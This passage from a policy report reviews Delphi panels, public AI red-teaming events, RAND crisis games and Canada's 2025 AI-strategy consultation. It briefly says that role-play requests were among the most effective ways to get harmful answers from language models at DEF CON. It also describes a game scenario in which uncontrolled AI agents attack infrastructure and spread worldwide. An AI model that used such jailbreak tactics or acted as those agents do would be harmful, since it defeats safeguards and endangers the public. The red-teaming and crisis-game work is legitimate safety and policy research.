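| Romanosky and colleagues | Not given in RAND's summary | 24 | Not given in RAND's summary |
| Stahl and colleagues | 231 | 41, then 26, then 43 | Unknown |

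Ojanen and colleagues report that 63% of second-round respondents (12 of 19) were "returning", meaning they had also answered the first round. This is not a retention rate, since only 55% of the original 22 people came back. The researchers deliberately included seven newcomers to widen the range of views.

Stahl and colleagues couldn't track individual participants between rounds because their ethics approval required anonymous data. At least 17 of the 43 people who made the final choices had not rated the measures in the second round, because only 26 people did. That round asked for 156 ratings of the measures alone, and the researchers think the effort discouraged people.

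Delphi panels don't always lose many of their members. RAND researchers who designed a Delphi method for rating policies on effectiveness and ease of implementation kept their experts through all three rounds in two trials. Saeri and colleagues also kept their panellists fairly well. They filled in people's earlier answers in later rounds, and many of the panellists became co-authors of the paper, which may have given them a reason to finish.

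A panel's composition can decide its result. Only one of the 19 people in the second European round came from industry. If five more industry members had joined and all had favoured self-regulation, the share against it would have fallen from about 80% to just over 60%. On the researchers' scale, consensus would have dropped from "high" to "low". Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of members may have increased the panel's faith in regulation.

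Only 163 of the larger panel's 272 members came through traceable invitations, so about 109 probably volunteered or heard about it through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The researchers could test this by comparing the first-round ratings of volunteers and invited experts. About 79% of the members who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and 4% of those who gave an employer worked at a leading AI company.

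### Agreement and the middle of the scale

Critics of the Delphi method say that panellists drift towards the middle when they see each other's answers. Two of these four studies, the European panel and the 2020 panel, can't have had that problem, because the researchers shared findings between rounds but never asked the same question twice. These were more like linked surveys than Delphi panels in the usual sense, so they also lacked the step in which experts correct themselves.

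The American experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures, which doesn't look like drift to the middle. The discussion may have changed their minds, but so may the news. Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, while the panel was running, and revoked his predecessor's order on AI the same day. A second group that answered at the same times without seeing anyone's responses would have separated the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

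Saeri and colleagues gave their panel charts of the group's ratings, the experts' written comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. This is close to the approach the accuracy experiments support, since sharing reasons improved accuracy more than sharing averages did. But the paper reports final ratings without comparing them to the first-round ones, so readers can't see how far the experts moved or in which direction. Pre-filling the experts' earlier answers also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

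Its final ratings suggest that the feedback did not simply pull everyone towards the middle of the scale, because agreement was not highest there. The researchers counted a consensus when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A middling score usually meant that the experts disagreed, so an official who reads a 3 as "experts see a moderate problem" would be misled.

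The European study has the opposite weakness. Its researchers measured consensus by adding up neighbouring answers, including neutral ones. They report "high" consensus on whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on large AI models because 82% answered "neutral" or "unlikely", but half of that group answered "neutral". Policy Delphis traditionally leave out the neutral option to avoid this.

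### Gaps in the lists

Panellists may also share blind spots, which a fixed list of questions can hide. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from a catalogue that merges 74 earlier lists, so they are unlikely to have left out a well-known danger, but their panellists would have had no way to rate a new one.

The form can distort the answers. One risk on the list was harm to AI systems themselves, in case they turn out to be capable of suffering. But the severity scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, and the experts said they struggled to apply it. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their charts and warn that its low scores don't mean it is unimportant.

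Comparing panels from different years is another way to look for blind spots. In 2019, the experts who answered Stahl and colleagues' open question named lack of transparency 19 times, privacy and bias 17 times each, and security twice. By 2025, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common worry in the larger panel. The earlier question was about ethics and human rights, which would have steered people towards privacy, and AI had also become far more capable. A government that had built its AI policy around the earlier list in 2020 would have needed a new policy within a few years, even if the list was right when it was made.

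### From the last round to publication

Most of these panels worked quickly, and their results took much longer to come out.

| Study | Time from first round to last | Last round ended | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | About 3 months | November 2025 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Up to 2 months | February 2025 | 25 March 2026 | About 13 months |
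| Ojanen and colleagues | 9 weeks | 18 June 2024 | December 2025 | About 18 months |
| Stahl and colleagues | Almost a year | 7 October 2020 | 23 March 2023 | About 29 months |

The longest gap was for Stahl and colleagues, who submitted their paper to a journal 11 months after the last round. It appeared online 18 months later. Between the last round and publication, the European Commission proposed its AI law and ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. This doesn't mean the panel's answers were bad when it gave them, but anyone who read them in 2023 as current expert opinion was reading views from before either event.

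Results can be published sooner without skipping review. A ministry that commissions a panel could receive the ratings and comments within days of the last round and leave the journal article for later. It could also bring the panel back for a short extra round when something important changes. The EU signed the AI Act into law on 13 June 2024, five days before the European panel closed. By the time the paper came out, the Commission had proposed loosening the EU's digital rules, including parts of that law. Ojanen and colleagues worry that the proposal would weaken enforcement, which their panel had cared about most, but the panellists could not comment on it because they had answered 18 months earlier.

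## Red-team exercises and crisis games

Members of a Delphi panel rate remedies, but people in red teams and crisis games (tabletop exercises) look for faults and are not required to suggest remedies. Some do anyway, and a ministry that wants proposals has to decide how useful those suggestions are.

### Public attacks on AI systems

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make eight companies' language models misbehave. In short timed sessions, they scored points for completing challenges they picked from a list. They could message the models but not inspect how they worked internally. The organisers found that ordinary-looking requests, such as asking a model to role-play, were among the most successful, so people without technical skill could also get harmful answers. The companies have since replaced those models.

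Two months after the DEF CON exercise, President Biden's order on AI made red-teaming a large part of its approach. This is weak evidence that the exercise influenced the order, because officials already liked the idea in May, when the White House announced its support for the event.

The organisers changed the format in 2024. They had 495 people test a single open model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and report the flaws they found. A panel from the developer judged the reports and paid for those that showed the model's public documentation needed to change. The findings therefore went straight to people who could act on them. But the documentation covered only one model, and the event set no rule for other developers.

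*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three more exercises, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024. Several coauthors work for Humane Intelligence and one works for the Singaporean agency involved, so they are describing their own events.

In the first, a pilot with the US standards institute NIST, any adult living in the United States could take part online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a safe test for an open event because they show whether a system keeps to a limit its owner has set, and nobody gets hurt if it fails. But how well a model withholds film endings may not predict how well it protects medical files.

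The second took place in person over three days at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The organisers chose the red team from the 30 best scorers in the pilot and had two teams attack products from four companies. The teams also had to judge whether NIST's published list of generative AI risks was a useful guide to testing, so the exercise tested a policy document as well as software. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the US government body behind the event, but WIRED reported in August 2025 that it was NIST. According to WIRED, the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and exposed shortcomings in the risk list, but NIST had not published its report.

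The third exercise, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested language models for bias across nine countries and languages. It produced data for benchmarks, standard tests that developers can reuse on later models, and identified subjects that Singapore's government is still working on.

| Exercise | Target | What outlasted the event | Rule or standard changed |
|---|---|---|---|
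| DEF CON, 2023 | Eight companies' language models | Published findings | None known |
| DEF CON, 2024 | One open model | Changes to the model's documentation | None known |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | Three language models in three everyday settings | A pool of tested volunteers for the next event | None known |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Products from four companies, and NIST's risk list | A report that NIST had not released by August 2025 | None known |
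| Singapore, 2024 | Bias in nine languages | Data for benchmarks | None known |

Kennedy and colleagues mainly recommend that other governments hold exercises like these. That may be right, but it is a proposal about testing and leaves open what companies should have to do. A regulator could draw a more concrete rule from the Singapore exercise, such as requiring developers to test a product in every language they sell it in. Someone would still have to work out the rule's cost, exemptions and penalty.

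Their short paper also gives no figures on whether the public found faults that companies' own testers had missed, though finding such faults is the main reason for inviting the public. An organiser could test this by giving a company's staff and a public team the same model for the same number of hours and comparing the faults each team found.

### Security theatre and the public interest

Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming can become "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. They accept that companies may make good use of it in private, but object that firms and officials cite it as an answer to every risk although the term can mean almost anything. The public could see specific examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises they examined. The developer in one of those three released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers usually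 disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts.

Outsiders can't tell a thorough exercise from a token one, because a company can publish the same statement about having done red-teaming in either case. Some secrecy about the findings is reasonable, since a list of ways to get weapons advice out of a public chatbot would help people who want to misuse it.

A 2025 report by the American research institute Data & Society, cited by Kennedy and colleagues, argues for exercises in the public interest. On this view, one reason to open exercises to outsiders is to let more people decide what counts as a harm. Kennedy and colleagues add that a company's own testers tend to rely on the company's categories and to resemble each other, and that general lists of harms fit local customs badly. A tester in California might see nothing wrong with a chatbot's remark about a family's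 caste or a dead relative that users in another country would find insulting.

The argument for public participation is strong for bias and offence, where ordinary people know best what insults them. It is weaker for weapons or attacks on computer networks, where a crowd lacks the knowledge to tell a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one. Public participation also doesn't answer the objection that these exercises are theatre. At CAMLIS, an outside team found faults in government guidance, and months later the public still had no official account of them. An organiser could prevent this by publishing, before the event, a deadline for the developer or agency to reply to each fault and say who will fix it.

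### The attack on *A Narrow Path*

People can attack a policy in the same way. The campaign group ControlAI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes measures to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. The first stage would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for models above a certain size, with national regulators and an international treaty to enforce the rules.

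In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research contests, invited people to find faults in the plan's six first-stage policies. They called it a sprint, though it was closer in length to a hackathon. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, submitted a critique of all six on 14 June, a day after the event began. Giftson objected that some definitions were vague, the rules on AI capabilities were technically unsound, the licensing scheme was unfair, and states had too little reason to sign. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* includes a copy of the summary.

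Giftson also proposed a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, and oversight that starts when factories make the chips. Both would make the plan stricter, which would probably make it even harder to persuade states to sign. A reviewer praised the point about incentives but did not mention this tension in the published comment.

Another entrant analysed how the treaty would fare in China and later published the work as *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*. The plan gives national regulators the power to stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies, but it relies on them being independent of politicians, which the entrant argues Chinese regulators are not. In 2020, after the founder of the finance company Ant Group criticised China's financial regulation, the central authorities stepped in and the securities regulator blocked the company's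 stock market launch at the last minute.

The Ant case shows that politicians can overrule a regulator, but in that case they made regulation stricter. The entrant's example from air pollution fits the worry better. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect their industries, and stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A province could protect a successful AI company in the same way.

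The entrant suggests replacing the demand for independence with requirements for competence, transparency and outside inspection. China's civil nuclear industry already works roughly like this, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The proposal is usable because it identifies the clause to change and a precedent for the new one. The precedent is imperfect because a reactor stays in one place, while a company can spread the training of an AI model over several sites. The entrant also warns that a company could stay under the size limit by training several smaller models and merging them.

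The entrant also considers giving the Chinese Communist Party a more direct role in enforcement, arguing that rules tend to work better in China when the Party is involved. But a regulator under closer Party control would be even less able to object if the leadership decided to break the treaty, and the entrant admits that this option is risky.

The objections reached two of the plan's drafters, Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, whom the entrant thanks for comments on the sprint entry. The entrant thought "modest revisions" would be enough, but there appears to be no published revision that answers the point about independent regulators. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* lists other achievements, such as briefing more than 200 parliamentarians. Miotti (2026) still argued for the treaty a year after the event, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

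Most of the objections were about how to enforce the treaty, so the fact that ControlAI kept its goal doesn't show that it ignored the critics. ControlAI deserves credit for inviting people to attack its own plan, and for acknowledging in the plan that it needs to keep improving its answers. The event would have been far more useful to others drafting a treaty if ControlAI had published a dated note listing which objections it accepted, which it rejected and why.

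### Two hours in an imaginary cabinet

RAND runs a series of crisis games called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. According to Girven, who works on the series, RAND had held 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of hundreds of runs.

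*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise for ten to 16 people that requires no preparation. They play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate the real official. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the world is as it is today except for what the organisers have changed.

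The first turn starts with an expert briefing the players on a huge cyberattack that has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players question the expert, agree on what they want to achieve, discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.

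The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have found that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The players recommend a new response, and then the facilitator asks them to reconsider what they decided in the first turn. In some runs, the players also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

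Notetakers record the discussion throughout. After several runs, RAND's analysts compare the notes and list the judgements that decided the players' choices, the powers and tools the players lacked, and the plans they wished already existed.

### What the players kept concluding

In all four runs of this scenario, the players' response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces towards Taiwan, but if it was a runaway AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so some players looked for steps that would make sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems.

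Players in every run wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do so. They didn't know which machines were in use, which were most at risk or how to work with the companies that owned them. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing to have been set up before the crisis. In one run, somebody pointed out that the runaway agents had probably compromised the communications networks everyone planned to use to coordinate the response.

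Smith and colleagues turned this into a list of seven capabilities and five plans that the US government lacks. The channel to Beijing is almost a proposal, since a reader can picture how an official would set it up. Most of the others describe only a need. For example, players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, but didn't settle whether that meant a new office or an agreement with AI companies. They also wanted a plan for talking to the public, but disagreed about the message. Some would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

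RAND has published results from other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a game about a race with China to build AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the series' game about a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members.

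| Scenario | Runs | Invented crisis | What players said was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4, with 50 people | Runaway AI agents attack machines and infrastructure | A way to trace the attack and shut down selected systems |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China launches a $200 billion AGI programme, then a US company says it has built AGI | A way to check claims about what AI can do |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 people | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Better disease surveillance and early warning |
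| European games | 3, with 15 to 20 people each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | An agreed threshold for a national crisis, and independent testing of models |

The top request in the pandemic game was better disease surveillance, which public health officials have long wanted. It is a safe investment because it would also help against a natural outbreak. Players disagreed more on questions specific to AI, such as whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

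In several of these games, the government can't judge an AI system without help from the company that built it. The problem was worst for the European players. In their scenario, the state had funded and promoted the company, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, and the government lost whatever influence it had gained by dealing with one company.

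### The race in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game that covers years of invented events, players act as the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, computing power and data as each tries to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average.

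Players stole each other's models and methods in game after game. The companies told governments that they took safety seriously but often neglected it in private. The companies usually sided with their own country. The side that was falling behind often used military force to stop the leading side from deploying its system. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Rivals rarely cooperated unless a government forced them to, and players often cheated on the agreements they made.

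The evidence comes from the game's three lead facilitators, who answered structured questions from an expert in drawing out people's judgements. They were well placed to notice patterns across 43 games, but people tend to remember the dramatic ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't have outsiders code recordings of the games, which would have shown how often each pattern occurred.

The closest thing to a proposal came from the facilitators, who now think rival states need an agreement that protects each state's autonomy and values, whatever its political system, before anyone builds transformative AI. They concede researchers have barely studied how to write one. They also say running the game has made them more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept that China might win the race, provided an agreement protects Western states. They may have drawn these views from the players,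 or they may have grown used to their own assumptions over 43 runs of the game.

### When the organisers invent the crisis

A game can't show how likely its own scenario is, however many times people play it. RAND's team focused on loss of control because the consequences could be enormous, but acknowledged that it was unclear how it might happen. Intelligence Rising puts its players in a race and was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that they race and that the game ends badly. If the rules had let companies earn more by sharing safety research than by rushing, players might have cooperated more often.

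The organisers' choices also affect the detailed conclusions. Players in the robot game called for better ways to trace an attack, but the scenario had hidden the attacker's identity for the whole first turn. The European games came from a partnership between RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Players concluded that governments need their own technical experts to test AI models, which is what the UK institute does. They may well be right, but the scenario had given their imaginary government only the developer's account to go on.

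The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 people in the four runs of the robot game, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of the officials played in the same run, so the other three runs mainly show what researchers think officials would do. If the government has a secret shutdown plan, researchers may wrongly believe that none exists. The run made up entirely of officials is therefore the best check, and its players also doubted that the government could shut down the affected systems.

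A game can show that a group of experienced people, faced with a particular problem, didn't know who could act or how. That finding holds even if the scenario is unlikely, because a criminal gang or a faulty software update could also make a government want to disconnect a data centre, and officials would need the same legal power. Many of the gaps that players report are easy to check afterwards, so a wrong guess made during the game takes an afternoon to correct. A lawyer can look up whether any law lets a minister order a data centre offline, and a diplomat can find out whether the channel to Beijing exists.

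RAND plans to vary the robot scenario, for example by giving players a quick way to trace the attack or by letting them criticise plans RAND has already drafted. These changes would bring the games much closer to testing proposals. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without the tracing tool, and the tool did not improve their decisions, money for tracing tools might be better spent on backup systems.

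Organisers could also make adoption more likely by including the people who would have to act. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day of scenarios with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to start assessing the hardest scenarios immediately and described its findings as preliminary. In May 2026, RAND ran a "cyber surprise" exercise at a Californian retreat for officials from six US federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI companies. Sunnylands (2026), the retreat's host, reported new relationships and more urgency, which are real benefits but not a new power or a written plan.

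### Turning faults into clauses

A crisis game is most useful before anyone drafts the law. A ministry planning a law that would let it order a dangerous AI service offline could invite the officials who would be on duty, give them a crisis and see where they get stuck. They might discover that two departments each expect the other to give the order, or that the minister responsible for the order also promotes the service's provider at trade fairs. Drafters could then name one official and a deputy to give the order, and assign the decision to a department that has no stake in the provider.

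Once there is a draft, lawyers and engineers can attack the wording. They might notice that the law covers services a company runs but not models people have already downloaded, which was the trap in the second turn of the European game. If the drafters have no good answer, they could at least mention the gap in the notes to the bill, so that members of parliament don't vote for it believing it covers everything.

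Somebody has to turn these findings into policy, which is a different job from finding faults. The players in the robot game wanted a way to shut down selected machines, but in the runs that discussed built-in switches, they worried about security, civil rights and the number of companies involved. A ministry could give each gap to a policy memo's author, with a few weeks to write a clause specifying who may give the order, on what evidence, for how long and who pays for the damage. The people who found the gap could then come back for an hour to look for ways the clause could fail.

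## Fast public consultations on AI in Canada, Taiwan, California and the EU

Governments also consult the public on AI, often for only a few weeks. In Canada anyone could write in, and the government published the raw answers, so outsiders can check how it interpreted them. Taiwan and the European Commission instead chose small groups of participants by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

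Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, wanted a new national AI strategy. The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consulted the public from 1 to 31 October 2025. Its online questionnaire had 26 open questions on eight themes, including research, business adoption, safety and security. Solomon also appointed a task force of experts, who were each to consult their networks on one theme and report in November.

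Early news stories reported that the task force had 27 members. Scassa recounts that a large group of Black scholars then complained to the minister and the party leaders that nobody on it came from Canada's Black communities, and the government hurriedly added a Black law student, bringing the total to 28. According to ISED's results page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, the 28 members wrote 32 reports because some sent more than one.

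More than 11,300 people and organisations answered the questionnaire. ISED's full summary of the results, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), calls this the largest public consultation in the ministry's history. Respondents gave about 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each out of a possible 26. About 83% responded as individuals and the rest on behalf of organisations.

It is hard to tell how closely the respondents resembled the Canadian population, because most skipped the questions about themselves. About 3,100 gave their age, and only 5% of those were 65 or older, compared with about a fifth of Canadians. Of the similar number who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of the population and one of the country's three national AI institutes. The ministry reports on its web page that 35% came from the technology industry, but that is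 a share of the 1,860 who named a sector and leaves out the other 9,400.

### The complaint that industry dominated

Scassa said in October that the task force was "skewed towards industry voices", in a news story carried by Darpan Magazine. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28 members. Twelve worked for companies or investment firms, or advised them. Two more led groups that represent technology entrepreneurs, bringing the industry total to half. Eight came from universities, including the law student. The remaining six included one person from a trade union and one from a First Nations technology organisation.

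By this count, industry was the largest group but not a majority. The balance was worse within some themes. Eight of the ten members covering business adoption, commercialisation and the growth of Canadian AI companies came from industry, and the other two both worked with the same start-up programme. Nobody from a union, a consumer group or a civil liberties organisation advised on those themes, although workers and customers are affected when businesses adopt AI.

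The Canadian Union of Public Employees had a researcher among the task force's 28 members. But in a letter to Solomon (CUPE, 2025), the union argued that the line-up appeared to favour commercial or institutional interests, and asked for more unions, privacy experts and human rights groups.

The government's ties to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, show how close it was to the industry. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, was one of four task force members assigned to safety and public trust, and ISED used a Cohere model to help analyse the answers. In the finished strategy, the government presented Cohere as a national success and promised to help Canadian developers of such models grow. In her report, quoted in BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*, Pineau urged the government to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" on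 AI to avoid losing investment. Distrust is a problem for a company that sells AI, but a member of the public might see it as a reasonable response to the risks.

None of this proves improper influence. Canada has few companies like Cohere, so a government that seeks advice from one will probably be told to support such companies. Founders also know things a ministry needs to know, such as how long it takes to sell software to a government department. The difficulty arises when the same group also defines the problem.

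### The boycott and the People's Consultation

Before the deadline, dozens of organisations and more than 120 individuals signed an open letter rejecting the sprint. According to the Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025), they wanted a new deadline of 2 February 2026 and a more representative task force, and they asked ISED to rewrite the questionnaire. The signatories called the exercise a "facade for manufacturing consent", according to Citizen Lab (2025), a University of Toronto research group whose staff signed the letter. They refused to take part and promised to hold their own consultation.

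They had a point about the questions. One asked, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Another asked how to tell whether Canada was "meaningfully engaging with and adopting AI". Three questions were about trust and safety and three were about security, but no question asked about job losses, environmental damage, the use of artists' work to build AI systems, or where Canada should avoid using AI.

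Respondents brought up these subjects anyway. ISED's summary records worries about jobs and the environment under many themes, and calls for artists to have a right to consent and fair pay. Because respondents could answer in open text boxes, a slanted question did less damage than it would in a survey with fixed options, though people put off by the whole exercise may never have opened the form.

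The boycott also had a drawback for the boycotters, whose views are missing from the 64,600 answers that journalists and researchers will go on using. But the government had also accepted close to 300 separate letters and papers, some from unions and human rights groups, so refusing the questionnaire did not shut out every critic.

The rival People's Consultation on AI took submissions until mid-March 2026 and gave communities a guide for holding their own small discussions. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for compulsory human rights assessments of public-sector AI. Another group suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI. Several raised a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British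 Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity without telling the police.

The organisers received 65 submissions, far fewer than ISED's 11,300, even though they kept their consultation open for longer than ISED's 31 days. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because some of the 65 submissions reported on a whole meeting. The organisers probably drew fewer because they had no ministry to publicise the exercise and people had less reason to expect an answer. The submissions arrived about nine weeks before the strategy came out, when officials had probably finished most of the drafting.

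ISED kept its October deadline, which gave the public 31 days to respond. An extension need not have delayed the strategy much. The experts missed their own November target, and ISED published their reports with its summary in early February, about when the critics had wanted the deadline to fall. The strategy came out on 4 June, seven months after the consultation closed. If everything else had taken just as long, one extra month for the public would have moved the strategy to July, and the full extension would have moved it to September.

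### A summary written partly by AI

ISED's staff processed the 64,600 answers with a system they built using four language models, one each from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the answers, sorted them into themes and wrote summaries. Staff checked the results at several stages. ISED says the method was months faster than traditional ones and that some of the published text paraphrases or copies the models' output.

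ISED aimed to sort at least 90% of answers correctly. If the system only just met that standard, it misclassified about 6,500 answers. These errors would matter if they were mostly in unusual answers, which a consultation can find and an opinion poll can't. If they were spread evenly, a few hundred misplaced comments would hardly change the picture of public opinion on AI training. ISED consulted outside researchers, who suggested a way to look harder for minority opinions, but it did not publish error rates for each theme.

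The summary also doesn't give the number of respondents who held each opinion. It uses words like "widespread" for concerns and "many" for respondents who feared an AI bubble, so readers can't tell whether that means 400 people or 4,000. In a small sign of haste, the page explaining how staff reviewed the AI's work makes the same point in two nearly identical sentences.

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, lists other gaps in the commentary *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. ISED did not publish its instructions to the models or its rules for classifying answers. Respondents could not opt out of AI processing of their answers. Although ISED described its approach as Canadian-centred, three of the four models came from American companies. Attard-Frost accepts that automation has a place in consultations of this size, so most of these objections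 would disappear if ISED published its method in full.

ISED also put the 32 expert reports through the same system, although they came to nearly 350 pages in total, which one official could read in a few days. A BetaKit reporter read them all and found that the members proposed very different remedies.

Michael Geist, a law professor, argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that ISED's summary hides those differences. He gave the 32 reports to two AI services, ChatGPT and Perplexity, and asked for the main themes and disagreements. He compared the results with the ministry's summary and found that the experts were blunter about Canada's slowness and about companies that rely on grants instead of customers. The biggest gap was on regulation. Some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage, but ISED's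 summary presented trust and safety as something everyone agreed on.

Geist's test has the same weakness as ISED's analysis, because he also relied on AI summaries. The instructions differed as well. Geist asked for disagreements, while ISED used its system to "identify common themes", and a program told to find common themes will produce them. He also overstates his case on government purchasing. ISED's summary reports that experts wanted the government to act as a first customer and to simplify its buying, though it leaves out their criticism of grants. But his main finding is easy to confirm. The summary of the expert reports never describes the split over regulation, so anyone reading only that summary would think the minister had received united advice.

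Scassa also points out that respondents called for "strict regulation" and "penalties for non-compliance" on generative AI, but that the summary's conclusion instead reports a consensus on certification, audits and education, which companies could largely run themselves. She calls this consensus convenient, given where the government was probably already heading. The conclusion isn't quite as soft as she suggests, since it also mentions strict liability laws, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. However, it mentions them in a sentence about security and doesn't mention them again.

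ISED deserves credit for making these arguments possible by putting the raw answers and all the expert reports online at once. Researchers often have to file freedom-of-information requests and wait months for such material. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords in the data and found that respondents raised the harms of AI about as often as economic growth. Keyword counts are crude, since somebody who writes about "the risk of falling behind" is not worried about AI, but others can check the result.

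### What the strategy took up

Solomon had promised the new strategy for late 2025. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it as "AI for All" on 4 June 2026. In *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, Ha (2026) wrote that the launch followed months of delay. The strategy aims for 250,000 new jobs within five years and for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12%.

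The table compares some of the requests in ISED's summary with the commitments in ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Amounts are in Canadian dollars.

| What people asked for | Who asked | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|---|
| AI education for everyone | Public and task force | Free basic training for all Canadians |
| More AI researchers and easier immigration | Public and task force | Nearly 200 funded research posts, up from 130, and faster entry for skilled workers |
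| Computing power under Canadian control | Public and task force | A public supercomputer, and $700 million more to help smaller firms pay for computing |
| The government as an early customer | Public and task force | A promise to become a "strategic anchor customer" |
| Certification based on risk | Public | A certification programme for trustworthy products, with no duty to use it |
| Independent audits | Public and task force | No duty to have an audit; $50 million for the state's AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models |
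| Strict liability | Public | Nothing |
| Penalties for breaking rules on generative AI | Public | No general AI law, but new laws on privacy and online safety |
| Consent and pay for artists | Public | $50 million to help artists use AI |

The government accepted nearly all the proposals that involved spending money, but few that would have put new duties on AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' sprint for Congress also produced mostly new programmes, and the French government preferred incentives when it chose among its climate convention's proposals. Spending is easier to announce because the people who pay for it are absent from the discussions.

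The privacy and online safety laws are the main exception. They could be strict, but that depends largely on bills that the strategy doesn't describe. The government promises to hold those responsible for online harms accountable and to protect people who talk to chatbots. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*, found that the strategy gave few timelines or details.

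Solomon's foreword describes the strategy as "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". That is fair on national control of AI but doubtful on prudence. According to his ministry's summary, respondents were widely worried about premature deployment and urged a cautious approach. A plan to increase business use of AI fivefold in eight years hardly seems cautious. Solomon could reply that the respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, and that an elected government may decide to go faster than they would like. Both are good arguments, but they are also reasons not to claim that the public endorsed the strategy.

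The sprint also left much of the detail open. In October 2025 respondents asked for clear disclosure of when companies use AI. On 23 July 2026 ISED began a new consultation on that subject, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), with questions about labelling AI-made content and tracking serious incidents. It came with a discussion paper and ran for two months, twice as long as the sprint. Following a broad consultation with a narrow one is sensible, but it means the sprint only started the work on these rules and saved little time.

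### What Canada would have done anyway

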